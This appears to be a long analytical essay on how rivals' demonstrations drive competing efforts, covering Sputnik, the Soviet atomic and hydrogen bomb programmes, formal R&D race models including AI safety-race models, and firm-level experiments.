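A demonstration can shock the people who control funding even when scientists already know what it shows. Naval engineers could read Cuniberti's proposal more than two years before *Dreadnought* was launched. Flerov had worked out by 1942 that the Americans had a secret project, but he could not order a Soviet one.

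A demonstration sometimes surprises the public but not the country's leader. In 1955, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would probably orbit a satellite by the end of 1957, according to *Bad Idea*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. President Eisenhower therefore had a good idea of what was coming, and he believed that being first would mean little. Most journalists and voters had no such warning, and when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, they wrongly concluded that the Soviets were far ahead. Congress then pressed for visible action while Eisenhower tried to limit the response.

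President Eisenhower learned little technically from Sputnik, but the launch put him under heavy political pressure. CSIS suggests that more openness beforehand would have made it harder to claim that the United States was far behind. But it doubts that any official statement could have competed with the launch for attention, since the *New York Times* mentioned Sputnik in an average of eleven articles a day that month.

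Seeing something can also affect leaders who have already read about it. Germany's naval laws of 1898 and 1900 had set out its plans for a large fleet, but Tirpitz claimed that the British did not take these plans seriously until 1904. That year, against his wishes, Germany showed its ships to King Edward VII at the Kiel regatta. Tirpitz said the visit gave the British an unpleasant shock. He probably exaggerated the visit's influence, given Bönker's evidence about British priorities, but he understood why a government might prefer not to display a programme that its rivals could already read about.

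### "Sputnik moment" as a plea for funds

A *Sputnik moment* is a rival's demonstration that is said to shock a country or firm into a large effort. People who want funding have a reason to declare one. Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* reports that American officials, including Barack Obama and John Kerry, used the phrase to argue that the country needed to catch up in clean energy and other technologies.

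In *The Sputnik Fable* (2008), the policy analyst David Goldston argues that such appeals rely on a false history. American research spending was already rising before Sputnik, and the later increases went mainly to defence and space, and more to development than to research. He also warns that funding prompted by a crisis can disappear when the crisis ends. Spending on energy research climbed after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, then fell sharply when oil became cheaper and President Reagan attacked government programmes.

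But lobbying can still bring in real resources. Goldston accepts that science spending rose in response to Sputnik, and CSIS, which also criticises the phrase, says the overreaction led to new agencies and billions of dollars for education and research. In Kingdon's account, advocates normally help turn a shock into a budget, so the event may still have had an effect even if they exaggerated.

Calling something a Sputnik moment does not guarantee funding. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* asks why the response to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, was so different from the American response to Sputnik in 1957.

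Domestic lobbying can also motivate a foreign rival. Werner points out that Chinese leaders can hear American companies claim that whoever leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage. If those leaders believe this, they have a reason to invest more, which gives the American companies a stronger case for funding. Werner argues from incentives and does not measure the effect on spending. If the argument is right, an exaggerated threat can become more accurate because people acted on it.

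## What do formal models and experiments say about rivals' responses?

Suppose a rival believes a project has probability p of succeeding and places value V on success. The project's expected value is p × V, and the rival starts it if this is more than the cost. Technical news mainly changes p, while news about threats, prestige or markets mainly changes V.

Suppose a project would cost a ministry 4, and the ministry begins with p = 0.3 and V = 4. A demonstration abroad then raises p to 0.95 and V to 10.

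| What changes | Expected value | Does the ministry start? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | No |
| Belief only | 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 | No |
| Value only | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | No |
| Both | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | Yes |

The expected value rises by 8.3. The change in belief alone adds 2.6, and the change in value alone adds 1.8. The remaining 3.9 appears only when both change, because a bigger prize matters more to someone who expects to win it.

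There is no single correct way to divide that 3.9. A historian who starts with the change in belief will credit it with 2.6 and the change in value with 5.7, while one who starts with the change in value will credit it with 1.8 and the change in belief with 6.5. Dividing the 3.9 equally would only be a convention.

The decision to start is even harder to divide between information and motivation, because it is a yes or a no. In the private-news test, the ministry receives the technical facts in a secret file, values the project at 3.8 and does not start it, so by this test motivation accounts for the whole project. But alarm without any technical news would have raised the value to only 3.0, and the ministry would not have started then either, so by the same reasoning information accounts for the whole project.

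Which change leads the rival to build also depends on the project's cost. At a cost of 3.5, only the change in belief would be enough by itself. At 2.5, either change would be enough, so removing one would not alter the decision. The same demonstration can therefore seem to work through different channels in two countries just because one can build more cheaply.

In this calculation, the cost is fixed and the demonstration raises V. In a race, a rival's success can also lower V, because coming second may be worth much less than coming first.

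### When a rival's success is encouraging

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models firms that race to complete a research project without knowing how hard it is. The "hazard rate" is the chance that a firm still working on the problem will solve it in the next short period. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, its competitors are further behind and less likely to win, but they may also conclude that the project is easier than they had feared. Earlier models had left out this encouraging effect. A competitor's response depends on which effect is larger.

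Invented numbers for Alder and Birch, the battery firms in the ferry example, show how this can work. A new cell takes two stages of research, and the first firm to finish both wins the whole market. A stage takes either firm an average of 2 years if the problem is easy and 10 years if it is hard. Birch thinks these are equally likely, so it expects a stage to take 6 years.

If Birch enters the race level with Alder, it has a 50% chance of winning. With two firms at work, one of them finishes a stage every 3 years on average, and it takes an average of 2.5 finished stages to produce a winner. Birch therefore expects to pay for 7.5 years of research for that chance, which makes sense only if the market is worth more than 15 years of its budget.

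Now suppose Alder finishes its first stage almost at once, before Birch has decided whether to enter. Birch would have to complete two stages before Alder completes one more, so its chance of winning falls to 25%. If Birch learned nothing about the problem's difficulty from Alder's success, it would expect the race to last another 4.5 years on average, and the market would have to be worth 18 years of budget to justify entering. But a success this quick is five times as likely if the problem is easy. Birch should therefore think there is a five-in-six chance that the problem is easy and expect a stage to take about 3.3 years. The expected race shrinks to 2.5 years, and the market value needed to justify entry falls to 10 years of budget. If Birch values the market at 12 years of budget, it would have stayed out before Alder's success, but now it enters even though it is behind.

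If Birch had known from the start that the problem was easy, Alder's success would only have discouraged it, raising the threshold from 5 years of budget to 6. The motivational effect can be negative, so a rival that already knows the technical facts may respond to a demonstration by giving up.

Choi suggests the model may also explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. Presumably a firm that reveals its progress risks encouraging competitors who were about to stop.

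*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that do not know how easy an innovation is. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, cut their research, and may leave the race. A demonstration can interrupt this decline, much as proof of feasibility can keep a rival searching after three of four routes have failed.

The battery example, like many older models, assumes that unfinished work is worth nothing, so a firm that has spent five years on a stage is no closer to finishing it than one that began yesterday. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) lets firms build up knowledge as they work and finds that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind tries to catch up. Whether that firm works harder or gives up depends partly on how the model accounts for past work.

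*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models an innovation contest in which the organiser can decide what participants learn about each other's progress. Disclosure reduces their doubts about whether the project is feasible, but it can also discourage those who are behind. The chance of obtaining the innovation and the time it takes depend heavily on what the organiser discloses and when. The organiser can also spread news of progress by awarding prizes for intermediate steps.

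In the battery example, an organiser who wanted both firms to keep working would have more reason to announce breakthroughs while the firms were unsure how hard the problem was than after they knew. A state or firm in a real race usually wants its rivals to stop working, so it should hide an early breakthrough and advertise a long lead, if its rivals will believe the claim.

### Knowing one's rank and cutting safeguards

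Researchers use race models to study how many precautions competitors will give up to win. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

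A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% risk. The leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the next team would gain nothing by cutting its own to overtake.

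For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the model's formulas give a risk of disaster of zero when neither team knows either team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also take risks if they are close in capability.

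Armstrong and colleagues note, though, that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Halving both in the same formulas gives a risk of 56% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. Complete ignorance is always the safest situation in their model.

"Information" in this model means the teams' knowledge of their rank, which belongs with the motivational effect. Capabilities are fixed, so no team can learn from another how to build AI. The model can therefore show whether revealing who is ahead is dangerous, but not whether publishing a method is.

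Its conclusions also depend on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins and that only the winner's precautions matter. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both in a model of two states. A higher score makes a state more likely to win but does not guarantee victory. The decisiveness parameter, m, controls how much a lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50.

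In this model, revealing capabilities can raise or lower the danger. If two states discover that they are close in capability, each cuts precautions, because a little more speed could decide the race. If they discover that they are far apart, they compete less, because the state behind is unlikely to catch up by taking risks and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing the race.

Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. When luck plays a larger part, a state gains less by cutting corners, and public knowledge becomes the safer of the two. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the order switches at m = 6. They also find that the danger grows if the loser's tests can contribute to a disaster, because each state then has less control over the total risk and less reason to be careful.

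Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Models also differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams usually add to it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) instead models a disaster that follows if an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold, and the most reckless player determines how far all of them go. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two players, and additional ones make everyone less reckless.

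Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with real races. They class the space race after Sputnik as a close race in which capabilities were public, and the missile race of the same years as one in which the Americans privately believed they were far behind. These readings are plausible, but the researchers chose the categories knowing how each race turned out. They also describe the American response to Sputnik in terms of speed and priority rather than safety, which is the subject of the model.

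A product launch can give a competitor evidence about safety as well as about which firm is ahead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately first. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. Its release also reveals whether its system is safe, which is useful to the other firm if their systems are similar.

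If private tests are very reliable, a firm has little to learn from its competitor's release, and both may release too early to avoid losing the market. If the tests are poor and the systems nearly identical, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk, and they can release less than would maximize their combined profit. In other cases, each firm will wait if it expects the other to wait, but release if it expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues attribute these cases to fear of missing out.

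### Telling Italian firms about their competitors

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms to test how companies respond to news of their competitors. Each firm estimated how widely its competitors had adopted AI and robotics, and the researchers then gave accurate figures to a randomly chosen half. Most firms had substantially underestimated their competitors' adoption, and those that received the figures changed their expectations of what competitors would do next.

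They also changed their own plans for robotics. Each percentage point a firm added to its estimate of the share of competitors that would adopt advanced technologies raised its own planned adoption of robotics by 0.735 points. The researchers found no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, but they could not rule out a modest one.

Because the researchers chose the firms at random, they can be fairly confident that the figures caused the change in plans, but random choice alone does not show why. A firm that hears that many competitors use robots may infer that robots work in a business like its own, or it may fear losing orders to those competitors. Cullen and colleagues present their experiment as a test of strategic complementarity, which means that adopting a technology is worth more to a firm when its competitors adopt it too, but learning from competitors' experience could also produce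 the 0.735.

An experiment could separate the informational and motivational effects by giving some firms the adoption figures for similar businesses in a distant market where the firms do not compete. Those figures would still be evidence that robots are useful, but not of a competitive threat.

The experiment also measured intentions, and according to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers did not check whether the firms carried them out. The firms were deciding whether to use existing technologies, which is closer to buying the kind of machine a competitor has than to inventing one.

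### An AI race for a £2 prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced against each other, each running a company. The researchers recruited 471 paid participants through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. In every round, participants chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more right away.

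The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize. Winners who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 60% for some participants and 90% for others.

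The researchers preregistered a prediction that participants would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their behaviour in the race, but it did not. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

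The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the competitor always chooses Safe. A single Unsafe choice then carries a 10% risk of losing everything, but otherwise wins the player the whole prize instead of half.

The result about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their competitor had just done so. The evidence about position was much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant in a model that accounted for each participant's first choice (p = 0.048, against the usual cut-off of 0.05) and not significant in a model that did not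 (p = 0.113).

The published coefficients also imply a different pattern for participants who had just chosen Unsafe, who were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The study's title therefore goes beyond its data, and the researchers warn against treating the associations as causal.

The rules of the game gave players who were behind another reason to choose Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so one who expected to lose could take the higher immediate payment at no risk. Real laboratories differ in this respect, because one that is behind can still have a serious accident.

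### From games to governments and laboratories

The race models are most useful for testing general claims. Anyone who argues that revealing capabilities always makes a race more dangerous, or always calms it, has to explain why the opposite result in these models does not apply. But using the models to estimate how dangerous a particular race is requires values for enmity and decisiveness, which nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify and suggest inferring it from how much certainty people express about technical progress. A demonstration may itself make people express more certainty, so this would be a poor way to judge what the demonstration changed.

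The models also assign each competitor one set of beliefs and one value for winning, V. Within a government, the treasury, legislature and scientists may disagree about both. If a rival's launch alarms the legislature but not the president, as Sputnik did, no single V describes the country, and the response will depend on who controls the budget.

The online race experiment is evidence that people copy a competitor's risky choices even in a short game with small stakes. We can't infer from it how strongly an AI company's board would react, because a board has years to decide, lawyers to consult and a reputation to protect. Participants also saw their competitor's exact position after every round, whereas AI laboratories usually have to estimate each other's progress from products and published results, which may be months behind the internal work.

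Neither experiment showed participants a new capability and measured separately what it taught them and how much it alarmed them. Researchers could do this by dividing people considering a difficult project into four groups. One group would learn only that the project is feasible, another only that a competitor is ahead, a third both facts, and the fourth neither. Any response in the third group beyond the sum of the first two groups' responses would correspond to the 3.9 in the ministry's calculation. Researchers can't assign governments to such groups, so evidence about states has to come from history.

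## Why did Stalin order a crash programme only after Hiroshima?

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed Moscow the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that an atomic bomb was possible and would take about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and two to three years of work. Churchill approved a British project on the strength of the report, but nobody in Moscow acted on it, according to *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap because the information was so good.

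Stalin, too, thought nobody could build a bomb of such power, according to Shamberg (2001) in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, and he took the first reports for a trick to draw Soviet resources away from the front. In mid-1942 Flerov, the physicist who had noticed the silence in American journals, wrote to Stalin to plead for a Soviet project. Shamberg doubts that the letter was decisive. Stalin had also received reports of German work on a bomb, and on 28 September 1942 he signed an order for research into whether a uranium bomb was possible.

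Kurchatov took charge in early 1943 with resources that included one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). On 29 September 1944, after a month reading some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, he complained to Beria that foreign governments had concentrated scientists and engineers on the problem on an unprecedented scale, while the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". He was short of uranium and equipment, and other organisations underestimated the importance of the work.

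That December, Beria took over the project from Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and it began to move faster. Fuchs meanwhile supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In July 1945 agents reported that the Americans would test it around the 10th and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on the 16th, and the yield was about four times as large.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 20 August Stalin signed a decree that made the Soviet bomb a crash programme.

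### Before and after the decree

| | Before Hiroshima | After Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74 at Kurchatov's laboratory in April 1944; at most about 1,000 in the whole project in early 1945 | More than 600,000 in 1951 |
| Money | 4 million roubles for the laboratory in 1944 | "Don't spare any expense", as Holloway reports Stalin's instruction |
| Control | One of many duties of Molotov, then of Beria | A Special Committee that could give orders to ministries |
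| Uranium | A mine in Tajikistan, begun in 1943 with a target of 4 tons of uranium salts a year | About 300,000 people prospecting and mining in 1951 |

The 1951 figures come from official Soviet records, but they exaggerate the decree's own effect because they include six years of growth and the work that followed the first successful test. A better starting point is the expansion that Beria and Kurchatov proposed in May 1945, just before Hiroshima. Their plan for the following year included another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, counting support staff. Holloway describes the plan as still essentially laboratory work.

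The Special Committee had nine members, with Beria as chairman and Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa as the only scientists. A new body under it, the First Chief Directorate, ran the laboratories, mines and factories. Other departments could not interfere in its work or even ask about it without permission. Beria could supply prisoners from the labour camps to build the plants.

On 25 January 1946 Stalin received Kurchatov for an hour, with Molotov and Beria present. According to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion* (1946), Stalin called small-scale work a waste of time and told him to proceed "on a Russian scale". He also told Kurchatov not to look for cheap ways or polish the result, because all great inventions had been crude at first. Stalin promised scientists better living conditions, and talked of country houses and cars. He was willing to spend more money to get results sooner, even though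 the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people.

### What Stalin saw in Hiroshima

Holloway thinks Hiroshima shocked Stalin even though Stalin already knew about the American project and had signed orders expanding his own. The bomb worked, it was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected, and its effect on a Japanese city was enormous. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway explains that they also thought Japan was close to defeat without the bomb, and concluded that the Americans had used it to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. It might end the war before Stalin could take the territory the Allies had promised him in the Far East, and intimidate him in negotiations over Europe.

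The two weeks before Hiroshima are a rough version of the private-news test. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin had read enough intelligence to guess what Truman meant. But he did not change the date of the Soviet attack on Japan, then set for 10 August, although he would have lost the gains he expected from joining the war if Japan had suddenly surrendered. After Hiroshima he brought the attack forward by 48 hours.

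There is some evidence that Stalin began to react earlier. Molotov, Georgy Zhukov and Andrei Gromyko each recalled him saying at Potsdam that the Soviet project would have to speed up. If they remembered correctly, news of a successful test was enough to alarm him. But he issued no decree until after Hiroshima, and it is unclear when he learned that the test had succeeded. Fuchs is supposed to have reported that the Americans would use the bomb against Japan, but Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan.

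Accounts differ on whether Stalin expected an attack. Shamberg writes that Stalin felt exposed to blackmail and even a nuclear strike without a bomb, and Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Soviet leaders thought their country would probably be the next target. Holloway argues instead that Stalin saw that the United States was tired of war and sending its soldiers home, and did not expect another major war for 20 or 30 years. On this view, Stalin wanted the bomb quickly so that Washington could not use its monopoly to dictate the peace. Holloway's explanation fits Stalin's behaviour better, because Stalin took a hard line in negotiations while he had no bomb, which would have been reckless if he had thought an attack was near.

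A well-known remark attributed to Stalin would support this reading if it were reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) quotes him as telling Kurchatov and others after Hiroshima, "The balance [of power] has been destroyed!" The newsletter neither dates the conversation nor names a witness. Its nearest citation follows a separate quotation from Kurchatov's assistant Igor Golovin, who remembered wanting to finish before an American bomb fell on them. The remark does not appear in the published extract from Kurchatov's notes of January 1946, though the extract has gaps and probably concerns a different meeting. The remark is plausible but is best treated as hearsay.

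Stalin issued the decree without waiting for a study of the damage. In September the Soviet embassy in Japan compiled eyewitness accounts and translations from the Japanese press under the title *Atomic Bomb* (USSR Embassy in Japan, 1945). The copy addressed to Stalin is dated 22 November, three months after the decree.

The technical plan also changed much less than the budget. In April 1945 Kurchatov had reported to Beria on four lines of work: a graphite reactor, a diffusion plant to enrich uranium, heavy water for a second type of reactor, and the bomb itself. After August the project pursued all four with far more people. If Hiroshima had mainly given the engineers new information, they would presumably have dropped some of these lines or added others.

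### Peace, distrust and Beria

The end of the war is a simpler explanation for the timing. Kurchatov had struggled to recruit people during the war, and Japan announced its surrender five days before the decree, so Stalin could start moving people and factories to other work. This is hard to separate from the effect of Hiroshima, because the bombing and the surrender happened in the same fortnight. But Germany surrendered in May, and that month Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people, perhaps because they expected a larger request to fail.

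Peace made a larger project possible, but it does not explain why the bomb became "Problem Number One", its name in internal documents, when much of the country needed rebuilding. Still, the Soviet Union also invested heavily after the war in rockets, radar and jet engines, where it had fallen behind, so it would probably have expanded its nuclear work even if no atomic bomb had fallen on Japan.

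A harder objection is that Stalin distrusted his spies, so Hiroshima's effect would have been informational because it convinced him that a bomb was feasible. Distrust explains well why he did little in 1941 and 1942, but by 1945 he had better reason to believe a bomb could be built. Kurchatov had read the MAUD report in late 1942 and advised the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Stalin trusted this advice enough to keep the project going through the war, though not enough to spend much on it.

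Hiroshima mattered partly because it gave certainty to leaders who could not follow the physics and had to rely on other people's word until they saw an explosion. Beria never stopped suspecting that the scientists might fool him. Holloway says that when one of them showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. The scientist told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that somebody might have heated it. After the Soviet test of 1949, he asked a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini in 1946 whether this explosion had looked the same.

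The review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* objects that Holloway assumes Stalin made every key decision and says too little about politics within the leadership. It adds that Beria directed the atomic espionage and was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the British and American plans. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote a former head of the Soviet nuclear ministry who places the project's turning point in December 1944, when Beria took control. Beria's ambition probably helps explain why the project was growing by then, but the project was still small under him in May 1945.

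Without Hiroshima, the Soviet Union would probably have had a growing research project in 1946 and would have started building factories later. Hiroshima made Stalin surer that a bomb would work and much more eager to have one. The second effect seems larger, because even the people who already believed in the bomb had not proposed anything like the programme he ordered.

### What the spies supplied

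The first Soviet bomb was essentially an American design. A resolution by the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) called for two bombs, RDS-1 and RDS-2, corresponding to the plutonium bomb tested in New Mexico and the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The American explosions made the stolen description of that bomb more valuable, since Khariton and Kurchatov could be sure the design worked.

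Soviet physicists also learned from intelligence why they needed this design. A simple "gun" bomb fires one piece of nuclear explosive into another. Plutonium made in a reactor contains atoms that split spontaneously and release stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction while the two pieces are still coming together. The bomb then blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted. Implosion is fast enough to avoid this. The physicists could not have measured the problem themselves, because they had no plutonium samples, and they first learned of it from the Los Alamos reports.

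Without the warning, they might have discovered the problem around December 1947, when a Soviet institute gave Kurchatov micrograms of plutonium for measurement. Scientists at Los Alamos recognised it in 1944 and tested an implosion bomb about a year later. If Khariton's team had needed one to two years from December 1947, its bomb would have been ready between the end of 1948 and the end of 1949. The plutonium for the first bomb was ready only in mid-1949, so the warning might have saved a few months or none. It would have saved more if development had taken longer, and the team might well have been slower than Los Alamos.

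This rough calculation leaves out what the spies contributed to reactors and enrichment, where they helped Kurchatov choose lines of research and avoid some mistakes. Evidence on this is still coming out. TASS (2025) reports that in October 2025 Russia's foreign intelligence service handed over newly declassified papers, including a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov on methods of enriching uranium.

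Estimates of the total time saved usually range from one to two years. Kovalchuk and colleagues put it at about a year. The Federation of American Scientists cites "some estimates" of about two years for all the Western scientists who passed secrets. Neither source explains the basis for its figure. The lower estimate comes from the institute that Kurchatov founded, which has a reason to give its own scientists most of the credit.

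Kurchatov could not simply hand the stolen results to his staff. The scientists had to redo the work, which guarded against errors and deliberate deception in the stolen material. Many believed another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems, and credited Kurchatov with remarkable intuition. They learned only decades later that the results had been stolen, and some found it painful.

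By then, some Russian publications were presenting spies as the fathers of the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov disputed this in an article that Shamberg quotes, arguing that the project rested on the achievements of Soviet physicists and that Kurchatov had set the right research programme from the start, even though he had "insignificant" resources until 1945. Good evidence supports the first point. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive, close to the 25 pounds in the MAUD report, which they had not seen. The German invasion prevented them from publishing this.

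Khariton was defending his own work, but his openness about having copied the American bomb makes him more believable. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly. Kapitsa seems to have wanted them to try. In late 1945 he complained to Stalin about the way Beria ran the project, apparently in part because it followed Western ideas too slavishly. He left the Special Committee that December.

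The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme later allowed a rare comparison between a team that had stolen information and one that didn't. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of the design the Americans were considering. The Soviet leadership set up two groups and gave Fuchs's information only to Zeldovich's group. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, thought of a different design with alternating layers of fuel, which the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. The American design turned out to be a dead end. Stolen information can save a rival years when it describes a finished bomb, but it can also pass on the pioneer's mistakes.

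### Finding the uranium

Espionage could not supply the uranium. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor needed nearly 50 tons of it, along with 450 tons of very pure graphite. At the target rate of 4 tons of salts a year, the mine in Tajikistan would have needed more than 12 years to fill that reactor. When Stalin signed the decree, the government did not know where the rest would come from, because it had never searched its territory properly.

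The first relief from the uranium shortage came from Germany. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there in May 1945 and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov said this saved a year in building the first reactor, as much time as Kovalchuk and colleagues claim all Soviet espionage saved. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons from the part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in eastern Germany, and mines there and elsewhere in Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium for the early programme.

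The Americans had tried to stop this by controlling the supply of raw materials. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But mining companies had rarely looked for uranium before it became valuable. Once governments made it a priority, they found it in many kinds of rock. Groves's strategy could therefore delay but not stop a rival as determined as Hiroshima had made Stalin.

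Kurchatov started the experimental reactor on 25 December 1946. The first full-scale reactor for making plutonium reached its design power in June 1948, and the plants that extracted the plutonium and shaped the metal followed over the next eight months. Enrichment went worse, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have used a gun design with enriched uranium if the uranium had come earlier.

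Kurchatov had promised bombs in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss the date. Everyone involved had money, authority, a proven design and good reason to fear failure, but they were about two years late because they had to build an industry first. The bomb exploded at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949, still years earlier than the Americans had estimated.

### The American reply

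The Soviet test showed the American government that its monopoly was over. In his foreword to Shamberg's paper, Raymond Franck, an economist at the US Air Force Academy, writes that American strategy had assumed the Soviet Union was about a decade away from a usable nuclear weapon. American designers could learn very little about bombs from the test, since the Soviet Union had copied one of theirs.

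On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller had already worked on the idea at Los Alamos during the war and organised a conference about it in April 1946. The scientists on the government's General Advisory Committee opposed the bomb, partly because they thought it would be a weapon of genocide. Truman went ahead even though nobody yet had a design that would work and the Soviet test had given him no new reason to think the weapon was possible.

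He was under other pressures besides the test. The Communists had won the civil war in China that autumn, and Teller was campaigning hard for the bomb. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, written as a personal view, its president puts much of the blame on Teller and accuses him of exaggeration and smears. But Teller had wanted the bomb for years without getting a decision like this one, so his campaign alone cannot explain the timing. The case fits Kingdon's account of a policy window, in which a shock gives an old proposal a chance to be adopted.

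Truman's announcement had much the same effect in Moscow. In the summer of 1949, a conference of Soviet weapons scientists had concluded that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible and recommended that Beria proceed. Beria was busy with the coming atomic test and did nothing, either then or in the five months after the test succeeded. When he learned of the announcement, he immediately asked Kurchatov and others to draft decrees, which Stalin signed in late February. In the accompanying letter, as Holloway paraphrases it, Beria wrote that the bomb would be difficult and expensive but that the Soviet Union needed one because the enemy would have one.

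The motivational effect is easier to isolate here than at Hiroshima, because the United States had not demonstrated anything. Soviet scientists had already judged the bomb feasible and learned from Truman's announcement only that a rival intended to build it. A review of Holloway's book in The Independent concludes that Soviet research was advancing on its own and that American restraint would not have halted the race. But a proposal that Beria had ignored for months became a priority within weeks of the announcement, so restraint might at least have delayed the programme.

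The first American test of a full hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, had surprisingly little effect on the Soviet programme. It yielded about 10 megatons, but Soviet officials did not know how powerful it was and were not even sure it was a hydrogen bomb. By 1954 they had aircraft collecting fallout and could tell that the tests in the Pacific that spring were thermonuclear. Holloway thinks this prompted Soviet designers to find their own version of the American design, although they did not work it out from the fallout. Before the Soviet test in November 1955, Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to the Soviet leadership about the new principle behind the design. They said the Americans had probably discovered it too, judging by the size of the American explosions.

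## What did Sputnik teach the United States, and what did it set in motion?

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Americans had been studying satellites for eleven years by then, and the US Army had a rocket that could probably have launched one a year earlier, so American engineers had little to learn from Sputnik about building a satellite. Within twelve months, though, the US government had founded two agencies, passed an education law and given satellites the same priority as its long-range missiles.

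### What Washington knew

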